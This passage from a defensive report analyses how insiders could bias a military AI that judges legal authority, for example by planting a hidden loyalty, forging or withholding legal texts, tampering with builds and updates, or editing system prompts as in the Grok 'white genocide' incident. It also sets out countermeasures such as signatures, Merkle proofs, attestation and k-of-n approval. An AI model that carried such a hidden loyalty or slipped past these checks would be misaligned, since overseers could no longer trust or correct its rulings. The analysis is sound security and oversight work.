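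There is less evidence on whether models rank legal authorities correctly. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models about deadlines that appear only in the regulations issued under Saudi Arabia's data protection statute. In six of nine answers, the models attributed the deadline to the statute itself. The sample is very small, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model would notice if somebody mislabelled a directive as a higher form of law.

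Summaries create a further problem, because a system may write them automatically and store them separately from the documents. The system in Yingyan He's thesis did this. When a genuine amendment was left off the list of approved documents, a filter withheld its passages as intended, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the system's summaries in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. A department that deletes a forged memorandum therefore has to rebuild every summary that drew on it.

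### Authenticated texts and version history

A department can rule out most forgeries by accepting texts only from the offices that issue them. The US Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal statutes and the *Federal Register*, digitally signs many of the PDF files on its website. For state law, the Uniform Law Commission completed a model statute, the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, in 2011. In states that have adopted it, a publisher that issues official legal material only electronically must preserve the text, keep it available, and give readers a way to authenticate it. Courts then presume an authenticated copy is accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

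These arrangements leave out much of what the component needs. The model statute does not bind the federal government. The Government Publishing Office does not issue classified opinions or rules of engagement, and a president need not publish every memorandum. The department would have to insist that the issuing office sign each of those texts with its own key.

A memorandum's signature covers the PDF, but the search software reads plain text extracted from it. An administrator could change the date in the extracted text without touching the signed PDF. The assessor should extract the text again on a separate machine, using the same software, and compare the hashes of the two versions.

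A version history keeps every text the corpus has held, with the dates when each gained and lost legal force. Presidents replaced the Pentagon's order of succession in 2005, 2010 and 2020, so the legality of an earlier act may depend on an order no longer in force. The history should also record who entered each date and which signed text justified it. Ordinary software can then stop a clerk from marking B's memorandum as revoked without authority, by rejecting the change unless it cites a document that revoked the memorandum.

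Software, rather than the model, should also choose the version of the law by date. When Huang and colleagues reminded models of the rules on which version applies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older law rose from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, which is still far too low. Prior and colleagues achieved their improvement by filtering the statutes by date before the model read them. However, their corpus came from a private website, because Germany has no official machine-readable database of past statutes. A department in the same position would have to build a version history itself and have lawyers check it.

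### How a Merkle tree proves that a text is included

Signatures protect individual documents. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, protects the whole collection with a single hash. For a corpus of 200,000 documents, it works as follows:

1. Software computes the hash of each document, giving 200,000 hashes.
2. It puts neighbouring hashes in pairs, joins each pair and hashes the result, giving 100,000 hashes.
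3. It repeats this, giving 50,000, then 25,000 and so on. If one hash has no partner, the software pairs it with a copy of itself.
4. After 18 rounds one hash remains, called the root. It takes 18 rounds because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, which is too few, and 2¹⁸ is 262,144, which is enough.

Changing a comma in any document changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root hash. The department signs the root hash and gives copies to several institutions outside its control.

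To check whether B's memorandum belongs to the corpus with that root, an assessor gets the memorandum and 18 hashes, one for each round, from the corpus's keeper. The assessor hashes the memorandum, joins the result to the first supplied hash in the right order, hashes the pair, and repeats the process with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the signed root, the memorandum is in the corpus exactly as supplied. With a sound hash formula, nobody could feasibly construct a false memorandum that passes.

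The 18 hashes take up 576 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The full list of 200,000 hashes would take up only 6.4 megabytes, so an assessor at headquarters could use the list instead. The tree is more useful to a brigade with a poor radio link. The brigade's computers could store the root and check each text as it arrived. Updating the corpus changes the root, and the brigade would need to receive the new one by a trusted route.

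### Why completeness needs a separate index

A Merkle tree can't show that the corpus contains everything it should. If an insider removes the amendment to the order of succession before the software builds the tree, the remaining 199,999 documents still produce a valid root. The keeper could not prove that the amendment was included, but the assessor would have to know about the amendment to ask for that proof. Some trees keep their documents in a fixed order, which makes it possible to prove that a document is absent, but not whether it should have been included.

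The assessor therefore needs a list of the texts that should be in the corpus, from someone other than the corpus's keeper. Each issuing office could number its texts in sequence as it signs them, and send each text's number, hash and effective date, with a note of what it amends, to an outside body such as the national archives. A gap in the numbers would show that a text was missing. If the archives built a Merkle tree from the listed hashes, in the same order as the corpus's tree, comparing the two roots would check all 200,000 documents at once. The list could identify a classified text by number and hash alone.

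Before a dispute begins, everyone has to agree on the index and on how to treat texts that aren't in it. If unlisted texts have no effect, A's allies could defeat B's memorandum by delaying its registration. But if they do count, no one can use the index to confirm that the corpus is complete. The safer rule is probably to send any case involving an unlisted text to a human.

An index with gaps can be worse than no index if the model reads it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models on internet technical standards, which replace one another much as orders do. Each model had to say whether an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the official record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. The models could read summaries of both the old and new standards throughout.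 The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught.

| Model | From the two summaries alone | With the faulty record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models recovered most of their lost catches but also raised more false alarms. An insider could therefore mislead a model by removing the amendment from the index, even if the amendment were still in the corpus. Ordinary software should compare the index with the corpus, and the model should not receive the index as proof that a text is in force.

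### Genuine texts issued to help A

All of these checks would pass a text that the proper office really issued. For example, A's staff might request a legal opinion against B's memorandum, A might sign a hurried order claiming the secretary's powers, or a general might revise the rules of engagement so that protesters outside the legislature count as a hostile force.

Rules against tampering can easily miss changes made with official approval. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require suppliers of advanced models to report any "unauthorized alteration" of retrieval corpora to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The bill also covers "manipulation", but neither term would probably apply to a legal opinion that the Pentagon's own lawyers wrote and an administrator added to the corpus with approval.

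The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose interpretations can bind the executive branch, offers documented precedents. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, points out that courts do less to enforce legal limits on national security operations than in other areas. A secret opinion can therefore govern what officials do for years without any challenge.

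In October 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel lawyers John Yoo and Robert Delahunty advised that the president could use the armed forces against terrorists inside the United States, and that the constitutional limits on searches would not apply to such operations. The office warned against relying on that opinion in October 2008, and the public first read it in March 2009. If a legal-judgment component had existed in 2005, its corpus could have included this opinion as authentic and binding advice on sending troops into an American city.

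President Bush authorised a secret surveillance programme on 4 October 2001, and Yoo's first opinion directly supporting it came four weeks later. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that Yoo had been the only OLC lawyer with access to the programme, and that the lack of the usual review had contributed to a factually flawed analysis. Other lawyers at the department examined the opinions in 2003 and 2004 and found serious problems. The acting attorney general refused to certify the programme, so the White House counsel signed the authorisation instead. The president agreed to changes only after senior officials had prepared to resign. Yoo's opinions were authentic documents, so an authenticity check would not have detected their flaws.

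Authentication can't establish whether a text is valid law. A directive that A signs as acting secretary is valid only if A is acting secretary, which is what the component has to determine. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the same point about legal AI in general, that whether a real source supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the source's status, among other things.

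### Publication, second review and delay

Publication would let B's lawyers, legislators and judges challenge a bad opinion before a crisis. It especially suits the law of succession, since an enemy gains little from knowing which official is next in line. But publishing rules of engagement would tell an enemy when soldiers may not fire. Even for opinions, publication can come too late. An OLC opinion of July 2010 on killing an American citizen in Yemen became public in June 2014, after a lawsuit and almost three years after the man's death. A sensible rule would forbid using any secret text to decide who holds an office, and would give a legislative committee a full index of all other secret texts.

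A second legal office can review texts that have to stay secret, as the lawyers who re-examined the surveillance opinions did. But review is weak if the reviewers can only advise. In early 2003, senior lawyers of the American armed services objected in writing to OLC's reasoning on interrogation, but the Pentagon's working group still had to treat OLC's view as controlling. An objection should therefore affect the component automatically, for example by changing "obey" to "refer" in any case that depends on the disputed text. Like the assessors, the reviewers must not owe their jobs to A or B. Approval by several institutions would be a stronger check than a second legal opinion.

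A delay of perhaps 30 days before a new text takes effect in the component would keep it from relying on a text written for the crisis itself. The delay would also block changes made in good faith. A president may need to name an acting secretary within hours of a death, and commanders sometimes have to revise rules of engagement the same day. A delay can also favor one of the two officials. If B's memorandum is a week old, ignoring it leaves the standing order in force and gives A the post.

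The component could answer each contested case twice, with and without the texts added in the previous 90 days, to get much of the benefit without ignoring new law. If the answers differ, the case goes to a human along with the recent texts. This would catch a hurried order or a late opinion without making either invalid. It would not catch an official who arranged a helpful opinion a year in advance, so the department would have to rely on publication or the second office for that. Of the three remedies, an independent review that can force a referral is probably the most useful for secret texts, because it works however early the official acts.

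## Signing and verifying updates

Corrected legal texts, new weights and changed settings reach the brigade through the update channel. Suppose the developer has trained version 15 of the component's model, and the brigade's machines are on a military network with no connection to the internet. The developer's build machine packages the weights and their software, and a release manager signs the package. A contractor carries it to the isolated network, the department tests it there, and an administrator installs it. An assessor then has to confirm that the machines are running version 15.

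Most of the checks along this route compare hashes or verify signatures. They show that the bytes are the ones somebody approved, but not how those bytes will behave.

### Building the package

The insider threat here is an engineer with access to the build machine, who can alter an update after reviewers have approved everything that goes into it. For ordinary software, the build machine translates human-readable source code into a program that computers can run. For a model, it also converts the trained weights into the format the customer needs, often with fewer digits per weight to save memory, and bundles them with default instructions and search software.

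Attackers tampered with Orion, software that many federal agencies used to manage their networks, while its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, was building it. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a summary from the US Congress's audit office, says that Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's network in September 2019, made a trial run with test code, and began inserting malicious code in February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a security company's technical analysis, reports that the attackers' program waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and restored the original when the build ended. A reviewer who read the source code before or after the build would not have seen the alteration.

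SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate, as the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported, and nearly 18,000 customers received it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, cites SolarWinds as a case of leaked signing keys. In CISA's account, the attackers didn't need to steal the key, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on signatures.

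A provenance record is a signed statement of which machine built a file, from which inputs and by which process. Such records commonly use an open format called in-toto. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, is the main standard for how trustworthy they must be. The levels in its *Build* track run from 0, which requires nothing, to 3. Level 1 requires a record, which mainly helps to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which exposes tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, to protect against tampering during the build, as happened at SolarWinds.

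For version 15, the record should give the hash of the final training checkpoint, the conversion software and its settings, and every file added to the package. The assessor can then match the checkpoint's hash to the training record. SLSA does not cover an organisation that sets out to make malicious software, though it can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the customer trusts. An SLSA level applies only to the package, not to the components used to build it, so a level 3 record for version 15 would give no assurance about an inherited base model. For AI models, these records are less mature than signatures. In September 2025, CoSAI placed full records of how a model was made at the highest of its three adoption stages, and the main model-signing software was due to support them only in later releases.

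A reproducible build is a stronger check because someone else can repeat it from the same inputs on a separate machine and should get an identical file. If an outsider had been able to do this for Orion, the two hashes would have differed. SolarWinds says it now uses three isolated build environments and verifies the signed output of each step before starting the next, which should make it harder for one compromised machine to alter a release unnoticed. Converting and packaging finished weights takes far less computation than training them, so the department could repeat that stage in full if the developer supplied the checkpoint and the conversion software. If the conversion produces the same bytes each time, comparing the two files would reveal any change the engineer made on the build machine.

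### Signing the package

A model usually consists of several files, and an insider could mix files from different versions if each had its own signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that avoids this. The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025.

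CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. If the developer signs at both points, it has to account for any difference between the two sets of files in the provenance record.

A valid signature confirms that someone with the key signed the model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes too far in saying it confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended, because the signer may not share the intentions of everyone else at the company.

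In the case of XZ Utils, a free compression package included in many versions of Linux, the insider was apparently the person who signed the releases. In early 2024, one of its trusted maintainers released two versions with hidden code that interfered with the login check on remote servers. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, judged that the maintainer was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and thought the break-in less likely. Liguori (2024) warned in a reply that the malicious individual clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older releases as well. A user who verified the signature would only have confirmed that the malicious files were official.

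A reproducible build would have helped less here than at SolarWinds, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the release files would have reproduced the malicious version exactly. Comparing those files with the public source repository would have exposed one part of the malicious code, which was only in the release files. But most of it was in the repository itself, disguised as test data.

Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the code because remote logins on a test system had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. The code was designed to stay inactive under some of the tools that programmers use to examine software, much as a hidden loyalty might stay inactive in a test. Reviewers can't count on a similar slowdown to expose tampering in a legal-judgment component, because the component takes no longer to produce a planted "obey" than a legitimate one.

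### Moving it to the isolated network

The contractor who carries the package can replace it, delay it or deliver an old one. A machine inside the isolated network can detect a replacement by verifying the signature, but an old package has a valid signature too. The Update Framework, an open design for software updates, deals with this by dividing the signing among four roles. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes them as follows:

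- The root role lists the keys that each role may use and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role lists the hash and size of every approved file. It can delegate part of the list, so the developer could sign for weights and a legal office for the corpus.
- The snapshot role records which version of each list is current, so nobody can combine last year's corpus list with this year's weights list.
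- The timestamp role signs the hash of the newest snapshot at short intervals, and each signature soon expires. A machine that stops receiving new ones can tell that someone may be withholding updates.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it normally sits on a connected machine, but a thief couldn't use it to approve a new file. The department can keep the more powerful keys offline. The framework works for model weights as it does for any other file.

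It is hard to choose how long a timestamp should stay valid on an isolated network. If it lasts a day and the courier comes once a week, the brigade's machines will have an expired timestamp for most of the week. If it lasts eight days, an insider can hold back an update for up to eight days before any machine detects the delay, and A and B might settle their dispute in a weekend. The department could run the timestamp role inside the isolated network, but then the administrators there could certify an old snapshot as current. The Update Framework also leaves the response to an error up to each system's designers. If an expired timestamp shut the component down, an insider could disable it by delaying a courier. Warning the staff and sending contested cases to a human would be safer.

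A release manager could also sign a special copy of version 15 and send it only to the brigade near the capital. A log of every release's hash would expose this if the brigade's machines refused any package not listed in it. The release manager would then have to log the special copy, and colleagues and assessors would see two different files called version 15.

Public logs of this kind already exist for AI models. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, records signatures in a public log, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced "transparent signatures" for models. The OpenSSF standard also works with a private copy of the service, which would suit a ministry that doesn't want to publish its update schedule. Bodies outside the department, such as an inspector general, should hold copies of a private log and compare them regularly. Otherwise, whoever keeps the log could show one list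 to the assessor and another to the brigade. Since the brigade can't consult the log online, each update package should carry a Merkle proof that the package is in the log.

### Testing and installing

A tester who favours A could test the genuine version 15 and pass a different file to the administrator. To prevent this, the signed test report should include the hash of the package tested, and the installation software should reject any package with a different hash. Each new version of a model like Claude replaces the whole model, as the Northern District of California noted, so the department cannot limit its tests to the part that changed. A tester could also invent results, but the signature would at least identify the tester, and the assessor can repeat some of the tests.

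The administrator could swap the file after the last check. CoSAI recommends verifying the signature again just before the machine loads the model into memory, which leaves only a short time for a swap. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes closing that gap by hashing the weights on the same graphics chips that will run them, inside a hardware-protected area.

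An administrator may want to return to version 12 for good reasons, or because they know it favours A. A machine that follows The Update Framework rejects any list older than the last one it accepted. To go back, the administrator would need a new signed list that names the old file, which would leave a record of who approved the return.

### Confirming which weights are running

Attestation lets the assessor check a machine without relying on its administrator. The assessor sends the machine a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The processor signs the number together with a hash of the software loaded at launch, using a key that the manufacturer can vouch for, and returns the result. The assessor then compares the hash with the approved list. The quality of this evidence depends on the chip's design, how current the approved list is and whether the manufacturer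 is trustworthy, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

The software may load the weights only after launch, so a basic attestation report may not cover them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also hashes the weights at startup. For each answer, it signs a statement that links the answer to the weights, the input and the standing instructions. These statements would help against an insider who left the attested machine alone and answered A's order from another machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that attestation does not stop anyone from running different software elsewhere. The brigade's systems would therefore have to reject any "obey" that arrived without a valid statement.

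*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that protected computing on graphics chips did not yet work across several chips at once, which made it poorly suited to large models, and that attestation needed more research before regulators could use it. Asad and Grunseid have since run large models in protected mode on up to eight chips, as reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed, while badly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field and measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Still, lost speed is no longer a good reason for a supplier to refuse attestation.

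The bigger doubt is whether attestation is secure. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a machine can extract the secret keys behind its attestation reports from protected Intel and AMD processors. With the stolen keys, an attacker could also run AI models unprotected on NVIDIA chips while the reports still looked valid. A contractor who hosts the component has physical access to the machines, so the assessor should assume the contractor might be able to forge their reports. Locks and cameras would help, but the department also needs a check that doesn't depend on the chip.

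One such check is to repeat the component's work on a trusted copy of the model. Rounding differences used to make this imprecise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that rerunning a model on ordinary software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the operator has recorded a few conditions. These include the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the machine handled together. The exceptions came from a rare kind of operation that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicted the exact results of four types of NVIDIA chip without using any of them.

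An assessor could therefore take last week's orders, run them through the approved weights elsewhere, and compare the numbers behind each answer. This could expose substituted weights even on routine orders that don't activate a loyalty, because almost any change to the weights would slightly alter some of those numbers. The assessor needs the numbers because two different models could easily both answer "obey". *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that needs only the output text and a shared random seed. The method reliably detected a model with coarsely rounded weights within 300 tokens (pieces of text). One-word answers would be too short for it, but written reasons might be long enough.

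Separate staff should run the trusted copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests using several verification servers run by independent teams, so that an attacker would have to compromise those servers as well as the machine that gives the answers. If the approved weights are already loyal to A, the copy will be too, and comparing its answers with the original's will not reveal the loyalty.

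### Changes outside the weights

An insider can also change the component's answers without altering the main weights, and a check of their hash would reveal nothing.

| Item | A change that would favour A | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing instructions** | One added sentence tells the model to presume that a standing order is valid. | A signature on the exact text, and a note of its hash beside each answer. |
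| **Adapter**, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model | Someone trains a preference for A into an adapter and loads it beside the approved weights. | A hash that covers the weights and the adapter together. |
| **Filters**, which block or rewrite messages | A new rule discards B's messages as duplicates. | A count of messages entering and leaving the filter, and a rebuild of its code. |
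| **Retrieval settings** | The search returns five passages instead of ten, and B's memorandum usually ranks seventh. | A signed settings file and a log of the passages the model received. |
| **List of recognised commanders** | A's name replaces "vacant". | A signed entry that cites the document behind the change. |

These items are small and change often, and an administrator may be able to edit them in a text file. The simplest remedy is to treat everything except the list of commanders as one release, with one manifest and one signature. The installation software must also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because the hashes of the listed files would still match if someone added an extra adapter. Attestation should cover the same items. The attestation in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* already covers the adapter and the standing instructions, but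 a military system would have to add the filters and the retrieval settings.

The list of commanders changes whenever an officer moves, so it would go out of date if it were updated only with each full release. With a delegated role, the personnel office could sign the list without gaining any power over the weights. In the running example, however, the personnel office may answer to A. Its signature on an entry naming A as acting secretary would be genuine but wouldn't show that A holds the post lawfully. Ordinary software should therefore compare each new list with the last one and refer any case that depends on a recent change in who holds a disputed post.

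### Freezing the system or updating it often

If the administrator never installs updates, an insider can't use a new release to bias the component. The stored hash stays the same for years, so any difference is a warning. But a frozen component keeps its faults, including any loyalty it already has, and its corpus lacks every law passed since installation. The surrounding software also accumulates known security holes. *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) quotes security professionals who describe a race to find and patch such holes and expect to be "doing this forever".

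Each update gives an insider another chance to tamper with the component. Suppose every release carries a 1 percent chance that someone biases it without being caught. Over five years, annual releases would give about a 5 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵), and monthly releases about 45 percent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The real risk probably varies between releases, and a small monthly change may be easier to review than a large annual one. The size of the change matters little for model weights, though, because nobody can read what changed.

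The SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks both endangered people who updated promptly, but they support different waiting times. The malicious XZ versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux when Freund reported them, so a delay of a few weeks protected almost everyone. At SolarWinds, about nine months passed between when malicious code was first inserted and when it was discovered, and few departments would leave security holes open that long. Waiting also helps only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime, and nobody outside the department and its suppliers is likely to have a copy of a military model.

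A department can reduce the conflict by updating each part at its own pace. It can install security patches for ordinary software within days, because others can inspect and rebuild the code. It can add legal texts one at a time as the issuing offices sign them. It could install new weights once or twice a year, on dates fixed well in advance, with the full set of tests each time. An unscheduled set of weights would then attract attention, and an insider who wanted to help A in a sudden crisis would need to have acted months earlier.

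The department could also consider having ordinary software block every change to the component from the moment two people claim the same post until the dispute ends. This freeze would stop a last-minute edit to the instructions or the list of commanders, but it would also preserve anything the insider had already installed and prevent the department from updating the component to reflect a court ruling that settled the dispute. The department would need an exception for such a ruling, and neither A's office nor B's should be able to grant it alone.

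## Requiring two or more people to approve a change

If one administrator's signature is enough to install an update, an insider only has to be that administrator, or to bribe, deceive or threaten them. A two-person rule prevents this by requiring a second authorised person for any sensitive act. It works best when the second person can see what the first is doing, which is difficult when the change is to a model whose inner workings nobody can read.

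### The rule for nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be "able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. An older Department of Energy order also requires each person to be in a position to notice a wrong operation, which would exclude an expert in the next room.

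The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out who may form a two-person team. Both members need training and a reliability screening, and two people whose screening is only provisional may not work together. A guard who controls entry to the area may not team up with someone inside it. The Air Force treats giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper as a violation, even if that person touched nothing.

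An assessor can apply the same standard to the legal-judgment component. If the access map shows that one administrator could have replaced the weights alone, the department has a fault to fix, even if every hash matches. The two keys also have to be separate in practice. The launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference page from The President and the Bomb. Two signing keys on one laptop would satisfy a written two-person rule, but anyone who stole the laptop would have both.

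The nuclear rule controls how people carry out a decision but does not limit the person who makes it. A separate Department of Defense directive makes the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons, so the rule protects against a rogue technician but not against misuse by the president. The component needs protection from senior officials as well as technicians, because the insider may be an official whose instructions the technicians would normally follow.

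### What the second person can check

Requiring a second engineer to sign off on new weights doesn't meet the standard for nuclear weapons, where two trained technicians working on a warhead can each notice if the other departs from the procedure. The two engineers installing the weights can't tell by looking whether they contain a hidden loyalty.

Nuclear crews sometimes have to check an object they can't see into. Before a flight test, they must confirm that a test assembly isn't the real warhead it resembles. The Department of Defense manual requires them to inspect tamper-evident seals, check markings and other differences built into the assembly, and measure its radiation. The radiation reading is strong evidence because it depends on the material inside, but there is no comparable instrument for detecting a hidden loyalty in an AI.

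The second person can still check a good deal of indirect evidence about the weights, and can directly read changes to the instructions or the legal corpus.

| Evidence | What the second person should do | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| **Hash** | Compute it again and compare it with the hash of the tested file. | A loyalty already in the tested file. |
| **Test results** | Repeat a sample, and add disputes that the first person has never seen. | A loyalty whose activation condition no test reproduced. |
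| **Written reason** | Ask who requested the change, and why now. | A good excuse for a biased change. |
| **Change to the instructions** | Read the old and new wording side by side, then test both. | Wording with an effect that neither the reader nor the tests revealed. |
| **Change to the legal corpus** | Compare it with the signed original and the index of texts in force. | A genuine legal opinion written to help A. |

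For the last two, a competent reader can come fairly close to the nuclear standard, but the expertise needed depends on the change. Two engineers might both miss that a new effective date determines who is acting secretary, so one of the reviewers of such a change should be a lawyer.

Each person who signs off on a model's weights should state exactly what they did, such as "I ran these 200 disputes on the file with this hash," so that an assessor can check it. Nobody knows that the model is sound, so signers should not write just "Approved," which suggests that they do.

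### How insiders get past a second person

Requiring a second person's approval offers little protection if both approvers are working for the insider. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from several industries for managers of nuclear facilities. About 10 percent of the crimes in one database involved several insiders acting together. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated such a conspiracy as a highly credible threat.

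Threats may also make two honest people approve a change. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to cooperate to open the vault, by seizing both managers' families. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. Screening for loyalty wouldn't have helped. A department could protect its approvers by keeping their names secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether they were independent of A. It would probably be better to publish which institutions the approvers come from, keep their names secret and give each of them a discreet way to signal that they are signing under threat.

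Requiring a second approver can also make both approvers less careful. Before an army major shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was monitoring the major's emails to a foreign extremist, but neither was. Two approvers of a software update could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other had run the tests. Asking each approver to record their own test results would make this mistake less likely.

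Too many requests would have a similar effect. At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, a new detection system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards stopped checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. An approver who has to sign 50 routine changes a week will probably stop reading them, so the department should require a second signature only for changes that could affect the component's answers.

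In an earlier scandal at Y-12, managers at the company that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the company earned $2.2 million in bonuses. A second approver who relies on test results should therefore find out who knew the test questions beforehand.

Bunn and Sagan recommend looking for such weaknesses with a "red team" of people who play the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar exercises against AI developers' defences. A department could submit an unjustified but harmless change to its own approvers and see whether they refuse it. Bunn and Sagan warn that realistic tests are difficult because staff who know about a test behave differently.

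### The change to Grok's instructions

A company can have a review rule and still fail to enforce it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball or a picture of a dog.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, called the change unauthorised. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised three controls:

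- It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could see and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review.
- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The company did not name the person or explain how they had avoided review, although Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an employee. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether requiring a second signature would have stopped the change. It might have if the servers had refused to load instructions without one. The person could have ignored a rule that existed only in a staff handbook as easily as they ignored the review process.

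An employee had already made a similar change that February, telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the instructions and complained, and xAI reversed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at the company, said the system was working as it should. But users found the problem only after the change was live, and xAI's promise in May to stop unreviewed changes suggests that it hadn't fixed the underlying weakness.

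Publishing the instructions has helped, within limits. In July 2025, xAI blamed some antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the published history, called the company's manual way of publishing changes "clearly not adequate" and recommended an automatic one. The same month, members of Congress asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). By November, xAI was regularly publishing instructions for several versions of Grok, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

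Published instructions may also fail to explain a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder in April, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The company might have used other controls, such as further training. The article also suggests that the May change may have had an unintended effect. The new instructions reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts, and the next day Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. An approver who read only the new wording might not have predicted Grok's response.

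Users noticed the change to Grok about South Africa the same day because Grok kept raising the subject. A sentence that affects the legal-judgment component only when two people claim to hold the same post could go unnoticed until such a dispute arose, so the second reader has to catch it before installation.

### Approval by k of n key holders

With k-of-n approval, a department can require more than two signatures, or allow for holders who are ill or out of reach. Each of n people or institutions holds a signing key, and the component's machines install a change only if at least k of them have signed its exact hash. Three-of-five approval, for example, needs signatures from any three of the five holders.

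Suppose each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that they would sign whatever the insider wanted. Two-of-two approval fails only if both are compromised, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Three-of-five approval fails if three, four or five are:

(10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²) + (5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. If each holder is available 90 percent of the time, the same method gives the chance that enough of them can sign. The table also shows the chance that compromised holders could block a good change by refusing to sign.

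| Scheme | Could approve a bad change | Could block a good change | Enough holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 81% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 97% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% | 92% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is better than requiring it from two of two in every column. Requiring four of five is much harder to corrupt than three of five but easier to block, which matters if an insider has already biased the component and wants to prevent a correction.

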